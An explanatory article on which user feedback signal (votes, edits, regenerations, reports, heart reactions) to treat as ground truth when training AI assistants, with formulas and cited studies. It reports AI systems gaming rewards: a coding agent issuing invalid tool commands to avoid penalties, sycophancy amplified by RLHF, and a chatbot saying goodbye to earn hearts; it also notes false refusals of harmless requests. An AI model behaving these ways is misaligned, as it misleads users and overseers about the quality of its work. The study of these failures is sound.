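# Choosing which human feedback signal to treat as ground truth in AI training

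## The feedback signals and how they enter training

Developers train AI assistants partly on users' reactions. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. In the next stage, called post-training, its developer adjusts it to give answers that people find useful. Much of post-training depends on human judgments, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats these judgments as a proxy for a goal that the developer cannot state precisely enough to optimize.

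As people use a product, it can record their reactions to the model's responses. Each kind of recorded reaction, such as a thumbs-up or an edit, is a *feedback signal*. Signals about the same response often conflict, so whoever trains the model must pick a *target signal*, the one that training treats as correct. They may also use one trusted signal as a guide to interpreting the others. No signal directly records the *intended quality*, which is what the developer wants training to improve.

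### One email, four records

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an assistant to draft an email to a customer who has returned a pair of boots. The draft is warm and well organized, but it promises the refund within three days, and the shop's actual period is ten. The employee isn't thinking of the policy, so she clicks thumbs-up and changes "Dear" to "Hi". Out of curiosity she asks for another version and gets a stiffer one with the correct ten days. She goes back to the first draft and sends it. Eight days later the customer complains that no money has arrived. The employee looks up the policy and files a report against the draft.

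The log now holds four records about one response. A developer who trusts the thumbs-up would conclude that the draft was good, and one who trusts the edit would conclude that it was close to perfect, since only one word needed changing. The request for another version would be evidence of a worse draft if the developer took such requests as dissatisfaction, although the reason here was curiosity. A developer who trusts the report would conclude that the draft was bad.

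The report is the obvious candidate for ground truth because it is correct about the refund period. But the developer, who sees only the log, can't tell that it is correct, and other reports will be mistaken or malicious. A model trained only on reports would also learn nothing from conversations in which nobody files one. The thumbs-up wasn't exactly wrong either, since the employee had looked at the tone, and the tone was good.

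### What the user knew, and what the click cost

The signals differ in who gives them and when, how much effort they take, and what the user can see at the time. The entries below describe typical products, and these details change with the interface.

| Signal | Who gives it, and when | Cost to the user | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs vote or emoji reaction | Any user who cares to, usually just after reading | One click | The response, rarely an alternative, not yet the consequences |
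| Edit | A user who needs the text, while putting it to use | Close reading and retyping | The response and the user's own purpose, but only the errors the user notices |
| Regeneration (a request for another response to the same prompt) | A user who wants something else, soon after the response | One click and a wait | The existing response only; the new one does not exist yet |
| Follow-up message | A user who carries on the conversation | Typing a sentence | The response, sometimes the result of trying it |
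| Acceptance or user refusal | A user to whom the model proposes a suggestion or action, on the spot | A click or keystroke | The proposal, before its effects |
| Report (a complaint sent for review that a response is harmful, wrong or broken) | A user who objects, at once or much later | Finding the form and explaining the problem | The response and possibly its consequences |

Some signals cost nothing to collect, and users may not know they are giving them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried several signals, including whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, "love" reactions, thumbs up and down, and written feedback. For most signals, it trained a classifier to predict whether a response would produce that signal. It kept comparisons by trained annotators as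 the main reward because the signals from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users edit a draft because they need the result, whereas annotators compare responses because they are paid to. They infer from this that edits are of reasonable quality. But users can still miss errors when they lack the relevant knowledge. The employee editing the refund email had good reason to want it to be correct, yet she left the false promise in because she didn't know the policy.

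The word "refusal" covers two unrelated events, and a log that gives both the same label confuses users' feedback with the responses it is about. A *user refusal* is a user's rejection of something the model proposes, such as the employee clicking "cancel" if the assistant had offered to send the email itself. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes using such refusals in a code editor, where the model gets a negative reward for each suggestion a programmer turns down. A *model refusal* is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked, for instance by replying that it cannot discuss refunds, and users may then vote on it or report it. In Meta's system, annotators checked for "false refusals", where the model declined a harmless request, and these fell from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic over successive versions.

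### Four ways into the model

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest way to train on feedback. Developers use the feedback signal to choose which responses the model should copy, then adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable given their prompts, one token at a time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT models are usually fine-tuned first on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then trained with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals.

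Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new response, and no human can supply them all. So the developer trains a *reward model*, a model that learns from feedback to score responses. Its usual raw material is the *preference pair*: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

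$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

As an illustration, suppose the reward model currently scores the correct refund draft 1.2 and the draft with the false promise 0.2. With a difference of 1, the formula gives the correct draft a 73% chance of winning and the false one 27%. But the employee sent the false one, and a developer who counts sending as choosing will label it the winner. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled winner, which here is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. With the opposite label it would have been 0.31. The pair therefore pushes the false draft's score up and the correct draft's score down, and does so strongly because the reward model had scored the correct draft higher. If many users faced the same pair and 60% of them chose the false draft, the scores would settle with the false draft ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx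 0.41$.

No step in this procedure checks the answers against the refund policy. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative, but in this case the chosen answer is not even better.

With a reward model in hand, the developer lets the language model write responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process drifts into odd text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

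$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. Meta's experience shows why developers limit this movement. Nie and colleagues optimized the twelfth version of Meta's chat model so hard that a reward model rated the new responses better 70.7% of the time, while the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

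The last route does without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each logarithm measures how much more probable the response has become since training began, and the loss falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. This is Bradley-Terry again, with the change in log-probability (times $\beta$) in place of the score. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, and it takes the labels just as literally.

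A signal's effect also depends on how it enters training. Misra and colleagues note that one edit can serve as a text to imitate, as a preference pair in which the edited version ranks higher, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. If the model imitates the email with the employee's one-word change, it learns to write the whole email, including the false promise. The preference pair teaches it to prefer "Hi" to "Dear" but almost nothing about the promise, which appears in both versions. The penalty is close to zero, so the first draft is treated as almost flawless.

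### Errors that more data removes, and errors it does not

Every signal contains mistakes. Random error and systematic bias affect training very differently, though developers often call both noise. Random error is unrelated to what the response contains, as when a user's thumb slips or a bored user clicks the nearer button. Systematic bias shifts judgments of a certain kind of response in the same direction every time.

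Suppose a share $p$ of users would choose the correct refund draft over the false one, and coin tosses replace a fraction $c$ of their labels. The correct draft then wins

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-c)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

of the comparisons. Random labels shrink the lead without reversing it. To put illustrative numbers on this, let every user know the policy ($p = 1$) and let a fifth of the labels be coin tosses. The correct draft wins 90% of the time. With 100 comparisons the standard error on that figure is 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.3.

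If there are no coin tosses, but 60% of users do not know the policy and choose the draft that promises money sooner, the correct draft wins 40% of comparisons. The standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 0.5 with 10,000, so more data only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

Experiments support the claim that reward models tolerate random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results for reward models trained on partly random labels and tested on clean ones. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better response, accuracy was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. It dropped to roughly chance, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random.

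The same experiments found that shifting the ratings systematically did little damage, which looks at first like a counterexample. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula, though. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so a rater who is generous to everything does no harm in a comparison. Where a system has to predict the ratings themselves, generosity does matter. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated raters who scored up to two points too high or too low, and others who scored erratically. Its models still explained more than half the variance in ratings with 30% of the data erratic. Systematic distortions hurt them more, and with half the data affected the figure fell below 40%. (The contamination levels differ, so the two figures do not give a clean ratio.)

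The dangerous biases are those that depend on the content of the response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes one that comes from raters' condition when they judge. It pushes in one direction, concentrates on certain prompts, and can affect many raters at once, so a reward model is likely to learn it as a real preference. Users who don't know a refund policy introduce the same kind of bias, and collecting more votes from them would not help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels to counter it.

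A feedback signal can also be wrongly called noisy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback in users' follow-up messages resulted from an unsatisfying answer, but training on that feedback improved scores on one benchmark and not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of this kind of disappointing result to the evaluation. When a revision fixed a problem only because of the user's feedback, language models acting as judges often failed to detect the fix and chose the worse version, so a disagreement between users and a judge does not show which is wrong.

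### From a lean in the data to a habit of the model

Training can amplify a small bias in the target signal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a shift that makes raters choose one of two responses 53% of the time instead of 50%. In Bradley-Terry terms, that is a score gap of $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. The drift penalty limits how far the model shifts toward the bias but does not correct the direction of the shift. Under the objective with this penalty, the ideal end point of training multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so a model that used to produce each kind of response half the time would produce the favored kind 77% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, it would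 do so 92% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that RLHF makes a behavior more common on a prompt exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the original model's responses. This holds for any behavior, including sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The theorem assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so improving either does not remove the effect.

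They then measured how often real reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Because every prompt contained a user's mistake, this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. When they sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, drawing more samples made sycophancy more frequent on the prompts where agreement scored higher and rarer on the rest. Optimization therefore amplifies whatever the reward favors, including accuracy. OpenAI gave a related account of the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, in which a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes probably played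 a part.

Length shows the same pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias toward long answers in preference data. Removing the bias afterward is difficult. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where length mattered to the annotators.

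A model can learn to exploit gaps in its feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding agent trained on user reactions. The developers at first discarded every example in which the agent had issued an invalid command to a tool. Invalid commands therefore never earned a negative reward, and the agent learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises but the intended quality does not. The developers fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures. An AI shop assistant rewarded when no customer reported an error would have a similar incentive, because an error that no customer notices would score as well as a correct email.

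Whether a signal counts as biased depends on what the developer wanted it to measure. If the shop cared only about friendly emails, the employee's thumbs-up would be an accurate label, and the report about the refund period would be irrelevant.

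## Deciding what the signal is supposed to measure

The shop could want several things from its email assistant, and the refund draft does well on some and badly on others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) treat the choice among such goals as a normative question for the designer, who has to say what counts as value before clicks can be evidence of it. They were writing about Twitter, where a user may reply to a post out of anger, but the employee's thumbs-up raises the same problem.

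### Five candidates for the intended quality

Approval in the moment is the easiest signal to record. For a joke or a bedtime story, it may capture most of what the developer wants. For the refund email, it reflects the tone but not the effects of the promise, because the employee clicked to approve the email before the promise had any consequences.

Task success means the response did what the user needed. The draft failed by this measure because the money didn't arrive when the email said it would. Task success is a better goal for a work tool, but it depends on more than the response. Whether a job application succeeds, for example, also depends on the other candidates, so the result doesn't reliably show how good the application was.

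A developer could instead aim for what the user would endorse given the relevant facts and some time to think. This candidate handles the refund case well, because the employee liked the draft at first but turned against it once she had looked up the policy. However, nobody observes what users would endorse under those conditions. The developer has to approximate it, perhaps by asking users again a week later, and may end up substituting an opinion about what a thoughtful user ought to want.

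Continued use is much easier to observe. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) judged Meta's candidate signals partly by whether they predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week. People tend to drop products that fail them, but the employee may keep using the assistant because the shop pays for it, and a user who has solved a problem for good has no reason to come back.

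The remaining candidate is the effect on people other than the user. The customer with the boots never used the assistant, and his complaint reached the log only because the employee passed it on. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) point out in *Constraining Participation* that people have to prompt ChatGPT before they can send feedback through its interface. A developer who cares about effects on people who don't use the assistant has to find evidence of them outside that interface.

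For the shop, the employee's endorsement on reflection looks like the right main goal, with the effect on customers as a limit. An email that misleads the customer is bad even if the employee would happily defend it. A companion app might need a different goal. The developer has to choose the goal before judging any signal.

### Users, annotators, specifications and outcomes

Once the goal is clear, the developer needs someone or something to judge whether a response meets it.

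Users know what they wanted, which is the argument for relying on their feedback. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators work from predefined guidelines, which may not match ordinary people's priorities. But the users who give feedback are not a representative sample. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to vote and that people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. The associations were modest, and the survey doesn't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. Still, among the 78 respondents who had never sent feedback, the most common reason was not knowing that they could. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve performance, and social or ethical concerns were their least common motive. Users also couldn't change their feedback after sending it, so a thumbs-up like the employee's would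 have stood even after she discovered the error.

Trained annotators have more time than users, and the developer can give them the refund policy. They can also judge responses that no user would bother to vote on. But they have to guess at the user's purpose, and an annotator who has never dealt with an angry customer may not know which phrases make one angrier. Agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they have judged this correctly, since people who follow the same guidelines can make the same mistakes.

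A written specification is a set of rules, such as "never promise a refund sooner than the policy allows". Rules can protect people outside the conversation, and critics can read them and object. But their writer can't foresee every case. A shop that banned all dates from its emails, for example, would prevent false promises but also withhold the information most customers write to ask for. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, discuss the same difficulty with reward functions that experts write by hand. Such a reward may work in the situations its designer had in mind and fail in others, so they recommend treating it as evidence about the intended reward.

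Checked outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests or a refund arrives within the promised period, are the hardest to influence with charm. But many tasks have no outcome to check, and others have one that arrives months later. A check also covers only some qualities of a response, so an email with the correct refund period can pass and still be rude. Outcomes can also depend on other factors, as when a bank delays a refund.

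The developer can trust different sources on different questions. In the refund case, the developer can check the date against the policy document and have the employee judge the tone. This division fails only if the training process then combines both judgments into a single label.

### When people do what they would rather not

A deeper problem with trusting users is that their behavior can conflict with their considered preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

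Their model splits the user of an online platform into two selves. The impulsive self responds to the current item, and if it likes the item the user goes straight on to the next one. Only when the impulsive self has lost interest does the considered self get to decide whether to leave. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the considered self while that self remains interested, and it costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item the considered self stays interested with probability $q$. The impulsive self wants another item with probability $p$. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are then

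$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each covers the part of the session that the considered self wants. The second term covers the extra items, which bring no benefit and each reduce the user's net benefit by $W$. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

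Suppose $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$. Sessions last five items on average and are worth 5 to the user. The developer then changes the product, and sessions lengthen to eight items. This could happen because the content became more lastingly interesting, raising $q$ to 0.875, or because it became harder to put down, raising $p$ to 0.75. The user's benefit rises to 8 in the first case and falls to 2 in the second. Raising $p$ further, to 5/6, brings sessions to ten items and the benefit to zero. Beyond that point the user quits, so a developer who watched session length would see steady growth until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only $p$ can change, the value of $p$ that maximizes session length leaves the user with no benefit.

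How much of this carries over to AI assistants depends on the product. Kleinberg and colleagues model feeds of posts and videos, whereas a task like writing refund emails doesn't strongly tempt people to keep going. Their model fits a companion chatbot better than it fits such tasks, and the same is true of an assistant that ends every answer with an enticing offer to continue. They also assume that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, and someone could object that impulsive enjoyment counts for something. They do accept that content that appeals to impulse can be valuable. In one of their examples, session length and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge. The developer can't find that point from session data alone and needs other evidence, such as asking people afterward whether the time was well spent.

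### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Even a user with no inner conflict gives feedback that is hard to interpret unless the developer knows what else the user could have done. Jeon and colleagues propose treating each piece of feedback as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $C$, made by someone who tends to pick the option with the higher reward. Many options are not themselves responses. A click on "cancel", for instance, has no reward of its own. A *grounding function* $\psi$ therefore maps each option to the behavior it stands for, and the probability of the choice is

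$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty in reinforcement learning. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. If the options are two responses and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

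In a side-by-side comparison the interface fixes the set of options, but with most product feedback the developer has to infer it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone who switches off a robot when they could have let it carry on, which is evidence that carrying on would have been worse than stopping. They also cite experiments in which people reward and punish a learner based on how its performance compares with their expectations. A thumbs-down may therefore mean "worse than I expected" rather than "bad". If expectations rise as an assistant improves, the same answer could earn fewer thumbs-up a year later. The choice of button can also be informative, since a user who files a report has passed over the much easier thumbs-down.

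*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when the learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

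In their small grid-world simulations, such mistakes often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type. They also prove that the losses cancel out on average if the person would have given the same feedback from either set of options and the learner is as likely to assume too many options as too few. The worst losses came when the person had missed the best option, the learner believed she had turned it down, and she also had options the learner didn't know about. In the extreme case, the learner concludes the opposite of the truth. The refund email is close to this case, since the employee never compared the two drafts on the refund period.

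Misjudging the value of the alternative also distorts comparisons between tasks. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the assistant's drafts are always worth 1 to the user. For a short reply, writing the text herself is worth 0.5, so she accepts the draft 62% of the time. For a long report, writing it herself is worth −1 because of the effort, so she accepts the draft 88% of the time. A developer who ignored the alternative would wrongly conclude that the assistant is much better at reports.

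### What search engines learned from clicks

Search engines ran into these problems two decades ago. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eye movements as they answered questions with Google, and had separate judges order the results by relevance. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. To find out why, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. When the judges rated the lower of the swapped results as more relevant, students who clicked on only one of the two still chose the upper one ten times and the lower one seven times. Their clicks therefore partly reflected trust in Google's ordering.

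Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. When the researchers reversed the whole list, students clicked on worse results. The judges' average rank for the clicked results was 3.27, where 1 is the most relevant, compared with 2.67 for students who saw the normal or swapped lists. A click therefore can't show that a page is relevant in absolute terms.

Relative readings of clicks did better. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, the developer can infer that the third looked better than the second. These inferences agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, close to the 89.5% agreement between judges. When the researchers reversed the list, the inferences agreed with the judges 83.0% of the time. The rule works because it counts only clicks that users made despite their trust in the ordering, and because it compares results from the same list.

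But a relative reading of clicks isn't necessarily accurate. Joachims and colleagues also tried the rule that a later click beats an earlier one, which agreed with the judges 67.2% of the time in the first phase of the study and only 46.9% in the second. Another rule, that a clicked result beats the unclicked one just below it, agreed 84.1% of the time in the first phase. That figure overstates how informative the rule is, because a user who always clicked the top result without looking would have produced 62.4% agreement.

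Comparisons between AI responses can mislead in similar ways. In the experiments for *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), annotators who scored single responses rarely changed their score within a session. The researchers therefore also asked them to compare each response with the previous one, and 70% of the answers favored the current response. Comparison cancels out an annotator's tendency to give high scores, but not a habit of favoring whichever response comes last. Randomizing the order at least keeps that habit from favoring one model over another.

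### Who votes and who stays silent

The difficulty so far has been interpreting the feedback that users leave. But most responses receive no feedback, and the chance that a user leaves any, called the *propensity*, varies with the user and the response.

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 responses and 9,000 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users vote 1% of the time, which gives 90 thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users vote 5% of the time, which gives 50 thumbs-down. Only 64% of the votes are positive, although 90% of the responses were satisfactory. The developer then gives the assistant a warmer tone, which satisfies exactly the same users but makes the satisfied ones vote twice as often. There are now 180 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, so the positive share rises to 78%. A developer who compared the two versions by their votes would wrongly conclude that quality had improved by 14 points.

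Feedback can also skew positive, so a developer can't assume that complaints dominate. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that ratings of a customer chat service were skewed upward, partly because of under-reporting.

The standard correction weights each vote by the inverse of its propensity. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply it to recommender systems. For $N$ responses, the estimate is

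$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{voted}} \frac{\delta_i}{P_i}$$

where $P_i$ is the propensity and $\delta_i$ is the quantity the developer wants to average, here 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. Each of the 90 thumbs-up counts as $1/0.01 = 100$ satisfied users, for a total of 9,000 out of 10,000, which is correct. The method works on average because a response with a 1% chance of a vote enters the sum 1% of the time, with a weight of 100. It can make a large difference in practice. Schnabel and colleagues trained models on ratings of songs that users had picked for themselves and tested them on randomly chosen songs. The mean squared error was 0.99 with the correction and 1.89 without it.

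The correction fails if the propensities are wrong. Suppose the developer keeps using 1% after the change of tone. The 180 thumbs-up then count as 18,000 satisfied users out of 10,000 responses, an impossible total that exposes the error. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ to make the estimate more stable. Here it would give 95%, which looks plausible, so the error could go unnoticed.

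It's also fair to ask where the 1% and the 5% came from. They depend on whether silent users were satisfied, which is what the developer was trying to find out. Schnabel and colleagues get around this with a small random sample. Suppose the developer has experts judge an *audit set*, a random sample of responses, and they find that 90% are satisfactory. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{vote} \mid \text{satisfied}) = \frac{P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{vote})\,P(\text{vote})}{P(\text{satisfied})} = \frac{0.643 \times 0.014}{0.9} = 0.01$$

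The audit set already measures the overall satisfaction rate, so the votes add nothing to that estimate. They are useful for training, which needs far more examples than experts can judge. But a small audit set gives only rough estimates of the propensities. With 200 responses, the standard error on the 10% dissatisfied share is about 2 percentage points, which puts the propensity of dissatisfied users between about 4% and 6%.

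Some failures remain even with a good audit set. If satisfied users vote more often on warm responses than on plain ones, using a single propensity for all satisfied users will overcount the warm responses, and training will favor warmth. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that the correction stays biased whenever an unrecorded factor affects both the rating and the chance of leaving one. For example, a user in a hurry may be harder to please and less likely to vote. Using a few unbiased ratings only to tune the propensity estimates does not eliminate this bias. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, lists how to estimate proper propensities as an open research question.

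Weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who never vote, because the method requires every response to have some chance of receiving feedback. Very low propensities also cause problems, because one accidental rating can then count as much as a hundred users' ratings. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that plain inverse weighting did worse than no correction on one of three datasets, where it explained 6% of the variance in true preferences, compared with 12% without correction.

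Wang and colleagues deal with signals that have no negative version, such as copying a response. A user who doesn't copy a response may dislike it or may simply have no use for a copy. Their method estimates two probabilities for each response: $y$, that the user likes it, and $t$, that a user who likes it would copy it. If the user doesn't copy the response, the chance that they liked it is $y(1-t)/(1-yt)$. If $y$ is 0.7, for example, this chance is 19% for a factual answer that 90% of satisfied users would copy, and 69% for a chatty reply that only 5% would copy. Treating every uncopied response as disliked would therefore teach the reward model to score chatty replies too low.

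On its best dataset, the method explained 79% of the variance, compared with 55% for a model that counted silence as dislike. But the researchers simulated the copying from datasets with known preferences. In a real log, the developer sees only how often users copy, which reflects both $y$ and $t$. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has separated the two correctly.

### A checklist for candidate signals

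A developer can compare candidate signals by asking the same five questions about each. (Han and colleagues used a shorter list, of availability, correlation with long-term satisfaction and clear sentiment.)

1. Is it informed? The user must have seen whatever matters to the intended quality before giving the feedback. The employee's thumbs-up passes for tone and fails for the refund period.
2. Is it sensitive to quality? The developer can make some responses deliberately worse, show them to paid testers and see whether the signal moves. If testers approve drafts with the wrong refund period as often as correct ones, votes can't teach the model the policy. (Measurement theory, which Milli and colleagues draw on, has more formal tests of validity.)
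3. Is it frequent enough? With 64% positive votes, the developer needs about 18,400 votes on each version to detect a one-point difference at two standard errors. If 1.4% of responses receive a vote, that means 1.3 million responses per version. Love reactions at Meta were rarer still, at about 0.1% of messages.
4. Is it unambiguous? Two people who read the log should agree on what the user meant. They would probably agree about a report that names the wrong refund period. They might not agree about a request for another version, which the employee made out of curiosity.
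5. Is it hard to game? The developer should look for the cheapest way to raise the signal without improving the response, because training is likely to find it. For thumbs votes, a warmer tone may be enough. Users can game a signal as well, for example by filing false reports against answers they dislike.

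## Thumbs votes and reactions as the target signal

Votes are an attractive target signal because users give them on purpose, and a thumbs-up almost always means approval. They also cost little to collect and come from people with a stake in the answer.

The format of votes is also a fairly minor obstacle. A vote covers a single response, while reward models usually learn from pairs. Han and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on a public set of preference pairs. They kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from annotators who had compared two responses, while a user who votes has usually seen only one.

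The more serious doubts are about what users know when they vote and how easily a model can earn votes without giving better answers. Since 2025, companies that trained deployed chatbots on votes have published evidence on both.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot attach a Love reaction (a heart emoji) to about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues preferred this signal to thumbs votes partly because it best predicted whether new users stayed. In their logistic regression, which controlled for several measures of first-day activity, a first-day Love rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

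The regression doesn't show that earning more hearts keeps users, since someone who already likes the product will both send hearts and come back. Its 10-point unit is also misleading, because it is a hundred times the usual reaction rate. The biggest gain in Meta's later live tests was 0.028 points. If the regression counts reactions per message, that gain would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if the relation were entirely causal.

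The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict whether a user would give one. They counted every response without a heart as a negative example, even if the user had not reacted at all. They combined this reward with two others based on annotators' judgments of helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

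| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts per million messages rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is barely distinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%). Han and colleagues calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The evidence for the 28% gain is much stronger.

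The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, but the Bradley-Terry formula can roughly convert a gap in scores into a preference rate. The gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 corresponds to about 52%. Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance.

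The responses mainly became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and almost no change in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The cheerful tone could be close to the intended quality for a companion app, but it is of little use to someone checking a refund period.

The increase in goodbyes shows how training on a reasonable signal can produce the wrong behavior. Users often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. A heart at that point may be good evidence that the conversation went well, but it doesn't mean that ending the conversation improved it. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and training on its scores made the chatbot say goodbye more often. When users typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both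 versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, since users rarely send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data but saw only marginal improvement. They relied on the safety reward to correct the bias, but both Love-trained versions still violated safety rules slightly more often than the baseline on test prompts.

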